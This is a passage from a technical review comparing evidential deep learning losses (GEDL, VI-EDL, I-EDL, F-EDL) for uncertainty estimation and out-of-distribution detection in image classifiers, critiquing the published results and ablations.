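They prove that the loss of Posterior Network, with its small entropy term, is equivalent to expected cross-entropy with an all-class penalty. The familiar-image part of the later prior networks' loss is also equivalent to this. But they write the 2018 EDL objective without its mask, so their result for "EDL" applies to squared error with an all-class penalty, not to the original loss.

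Shen and colleagues also correct two theorems about penalised losses in the 2022 paper by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman. Both proofs took the entropy of a distribution concentrated at a single point to be 0, when it is $-\infty$. One theorem claimed that too small a penalty makes uncertainty behave wrongly as data accumulate, which no longer follows. The other claimed that too large a penalty prevents convergence to the true probabilities. A stronger version of that claim holds, because any positive fixed penalty weight prevents convergence.

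### Does the setting matter for ranking?

Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only ranking inputs by their evidence, so the penalty weight would not affect detection if it multiplied every input's evidence by the same factor.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty's weight by training on CIFAR-10 with weights of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and averaging AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets. Detection was better at smaller weights, so the weight does affect how inputs are ranked. In a ten-class network with the logarithmic loss, the optimal evidence total is 10,000 units at the smallest weight and 10 at the largest, which correspond to uncertainty masses of 0.001 and 0.5. Detection was therefore best at the weights whose optimal uncertainty on familiar images is lowest.

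This result weakens the reply that only the ranking matters, because setting the weight to get sensible absolute values may make the ranking worse. It doesn't show that no penalty would be best, since zero was not among the weights tested, and it may not hold for other losses.

Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods work as energy-based detectors. Such a detector sums the exponentiated logits of an ordinary classifier and treats a large sum as a sign that the input is familiar. EDL uses total strength in the same way, and $\tau$ sets its target value on familiar images. This explanation does not require the evidence to be a count of observations.

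Their remedy is to take the uncertainty from several other networks. They train these on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. More data should make the networks agree on familiar inputs, so the target distribution can narrow as it should. In their tests, this method was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar inputs and mistakes, particularly on CIFAR-100, but it loses some of EDL's computational savings because all the other networks must be trained first.

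### GEDL and its moving target

Liu and colleagues built their own method, Generalized Evidential Deep Learning (GEDL), on the logarithmic loss and the all-class penalty. It doesn't hold $\tau$ fixed. At step $t$ of its schedule,

$$\tau_t=\max\Bigl(1,\;\frac{100}{\sum_{i\le t}\bar S_i}\Bigr),$$

where $\bar S_i$ is the average total strength at step $i$. They interpret $\tau$ as an effective sample size, though it depends on the network's own outputs and not on how many images it has seen.

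In GEDL, the prior weight also falls from the number of classes towards 0.5 as evidence grows. With ten classes, ten units of evidence give an uncertainty mass of about 0.06, compared with 0.5 in standard EDL. Under this rule the total strength is never below about 2.35, so the sum in the schedule passes 100 after at most 43 steps, and $\tau$ stays at 1 from then on. If the steps are epochs, as the definition of $t$ suggests, $\tau$ is 1 for at least three quarters of the 200-epoch training run. During that time, the best output on a clear image is a single unit of evidence, with an uncertainty mass of about 0.58.

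When distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, GEDL reached an AUPR of 92.6 with uncertainty mass as the score, 7.6 points above R-EDL. The paper reports this gain as 8.89%, which is the relative increase. When distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, GEDL was 2.3 points below R-EDL. Both GEDL results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6.0 and 5.1 points.

The ablation adds GEDL's parts one at a time and scores inputs by top projected probability:

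| Parts included | Accuracy (%) | AUPR, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.06 | 85.98 |
| All-class penalty | 86.83 | 87.33 |
| Penalty and scheduled $\tau$ | 89.43 | 89.22 |
| Penalty, scheduled $\tau$ and varying prior weight | 90.77 | 93.63 |

The penalty raises AUPR slightly but lowers accuracy by 2.2 points. The varying prior weight adds 4.4 points of AUPR, more than the other two changes together. Even that gain may be partly luck, because the complete model averages 89.3 in the main results, 4.4 points below its score here. The experiment is too noisy to show that the all-class penalty helps.

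### Squared error with a capped last layer

*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* combines the all-class penalty with squared error. Its method, VI-EDL, assumes that labels equal the class probabilities plus Gaussian noise, which turns the log-likelihood into the expected squared error of standard EDL. The variance term stays in the loss. The penalty's weight rises gradually to a final value of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for the blood-cell images.

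With the weight at 0.5, a perfectly trained network would assign only about a third of a unit of evidence to a clear, familiar CIFAR-10 image and report an uncertainty mass of 0.97. The paper is inconsistent about the range searched for this weight, giving 0.1 to 1 in one place and 0.01 to 0.1 in another.

VI-EDL also changes the last layer, to stop large features from producing large evidence. It keeps the angle $\theta_k$ between the features and a learned vector for class $k$, and ignores the features' length:

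$$e_k=\log\bigl(1+\exp(\gamma(\cos\theta_k-m))\bigr).$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the margin $m$. With $\gamma=20$ and $m=0.5$, the cat from the earlier example, with a cosine of 0.9, gets 8 units of evidence, and the house number, with a cosine of 0.3, gets 0.02, although a linear layer gave them equal logits.

A cosine can't exceed 1, so no class can receive more than about 10 units of evidence at these settings. But training can raise this cap by increasing $\gamma$, and an unfamiliar image whose features point in the same direction as a cat's would still get the same evidence as a cat.

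Tang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for at most 30 epochs. VI-EDL's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 93.6% on house numbers, 87.9% on flowers and 87.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.9%, 86.5% and 87.4% for Re-EDL. These figures average 89.7% for VI-EDL and 88.3% for Re-EDL, but the paper reports averages of 91.33% and 89.61%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, VI-EDL accepted 19% of house numbers, compared with 58% for Re-EDL. VI-EDL did worse on CIFAR-100, accepting 66% of images compared with 58% for Re-EDL.

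The gains on medical images were much larger. For networks trained on blood cells, VI-EDL's average AUROC over three unfamiliar datasets was 75.3%, nearly 19 points above Re-EDL's. Some unfamiliar images still received a lot of evidence. VI-EDL accepted a quarter of the kidney-cell images at the 95% threshold, yet its AUROC on that dataset was only 76.3%. For both figures to hold, the accepted kidney images must have received more evidence, on average, than at least 79% of the blood cells.

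Noise detection improved too. The table gives AUROC for separating clean CIFAR-10 images from noisy copies:

| Noise (standard deviation) | EDL | Re-EDL | VI-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53.15 | 58.60 | 62.16 |
| 0.10 | 61.20 | 73.25 | 81.52 |
| 0.20 | 68.75 | 86.40 | 98.59 |

Tang and colleagues ran a driving-scene test using 1,000 street photographs with synthetic rain or fog. VI-EDL's average uncertainty was 0.4126 on normal images and 0.5806 on altered ones. They list the difference as 0.1380, but subtracting the two averages gives 0.1680, so at least one of the three published numbers is wrong. Either difference is larger than Re-EDL's 0.0298. They report no AUROC for this test.

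### What the VI-EDL ablation can support

Tang and colleagues removed the penalty and the cosine layer separately and together. The first row below is their standard EDL result, added for comparison.

| Penalty | Last layer | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, flowers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-class | Linear | 82.03 | 80.38 | 82.24 | 82.57 |
| None | Linear | 66.93 | 33.32 | 65.10 | 61.84 |
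| None | Cosine | 80.32 | 81.51 | 78.18 | 78.81 |
| All-class | Linear | 73.87 | 82.52 | 73.36 | 78.37 |
| All-class | Cosine | 92.32 | 93.62 | 87.86 | 87.55 |

Each part appears to improve detection greatly, but much of that gain may come from better classification. The version with neither part, which amounts to standard EDL without a penalty, is suspiciously weak and classifies only 66.93% of images correctly. Chen and colleagues reached 90.20% with the same kind of loss, though they used a different network and up to 200 epochs.

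The rows with a linear layer and a penalty are more informative, because they compare the two penalties in otherwise similar networks. Replacing the wrong-class penalty with the all-class one lowers accuracy by eight points. AUROC rises by two points on house numbers but falls by nine on flowers and four on CIFAR-100. The all-class penalty does well here only with the cosine layer.

The low accuracy might be a side effect of the penalty's strength. If the paper did use a weight of 0.5, the best projected probability on a clear image is 0.13, compared with 0.10 for a guess. Repeating this row's experiment with a weight of 0.01 and longer training would show whether the all-class penalty is worse in itself or was only set too strong.

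### Changing the error or the distribution

Two other methods leave the labelled class out of any KL penalty. One is Deng and colleagues' 2023 method, usually called I-EDL, which reweights each class's expected squared error using Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation tells us about a parameter. The weight falls from about 1.6 with no evidence for a class to 0.1 at ten units, and it shrinks both the variance term and the error of the mean. Another term in the loss discourages very large evidence.

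Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, replace the single Dirichlet distribution with a mixture of $K$ Dirichlet distributions. Their method, F-EDL, predicts the usual parameters $\alpha$, an extra strength $\delta$ and weights $q_k$ that sum to 1. The $k$th distribution in the mixture has weight $q_k$ and adds $\delta$ to class $k$'s parameter. For a digit that could be a 7 or a 9, the mixture can have one peak near "certainly 7" and another near "certainly 9", which a single Dirichlet distribution with parameters above 1 can't do.

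The F-EDL loss is the expected squared error under this mixture plus $\lVert y-q\rVert^2$, a term that trains the mixture weights $q$ to match the label $y$. The loss has no KL penalty. Yoon and Kim instead limit evidence by constraining how much the network's layers can amplify their inputs.

| Method | Fit to the label | Variance term | Penalty on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EDL | Expected squared error | Kept | Wrong-class |
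| I-EDL | Squared error weighted by Fisher information | Kept, reweighted | Wrong-class, plus a Fisher-information term |
| GEDL | Expected cross-entropy | Not separate | All-class |
| VI-EDL | Expected squared error | Kept | All-class |
| F-EDL | Expected squared error under a mixture | Kept, for the mixture | No KL penalty |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, Yoon and Kim report an AUPR of 91.2 for F-EDL, compared with 83.0 for I-EDL and 79.1 for standard EDL. Chen and colleagues later raised the EDL figure to 82.3 by retraining, so I-EDL's lead over it is doubtful. F-EDL's result also depends on its own score, the summed variance of the class probabilities. When Liu and colleagues scored F-EDL by uncertainty mass instead, it reached only 61.0.

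Yoon and Kim also trained on handwritten digits, many of them ambiguous, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Standard EDL gave many ambiguous digits as much uncertainty as the clothing, as expected from the argument against the wrong-class penalty. Its AUPR was 92.2, compared with 99.8 for F-EDL.

Most of that improvement doesn't need the new distribution. One variant sets $\delta=1$ and makes the weights proportional to $\alpha$, which reduces the mixture to an ordinary Dirichlet distribution, and it still scored 97.9. This variant has no KL penalty, but it also differs from standard EDL in its evidence function, prior and constrained layers, so the difference in score can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

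F-EDL's average uncertainty fell steadily as the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, while standard EDL's showed no consistent trend. This seems to answer the complaint that evidential uncertainty ignores the amount of data, but variance also falls when the projected probabilities move towards 0 or 1, which tends to happen as a classifier improves. The loss has no term for the number of training images, and Yoon and Kim acknowledge that F-EDL still relies on outside regularisation to control its uncertainty.

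VI-EDL and F-EDL both beat R-EDL or Re-EDL on house numbers while keeping the variance term that those methods remove. With an all-class penalty, that term has little effect on clear images. In the ten-class example with a weight of 0.1, removing it lowers the best evidence only from 5.3 units to 4.7. Neither paper tested its method without the variance term, so the results show that good detection is possible with the term but don't establish that the term is harmless.

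Removing the term doesn't guarantee better detection either. Yoon and Kim trained both methods on a version of CIFAR-10 with moderately unequal class sizes and tested detection on images of house numbers. R-EDL had an AUPR of 60.6, compared with 72.2 for standard EDL, even though it classified the familiar images more accurately. The two methods also differ in prior weight, which may explain the gap instead.
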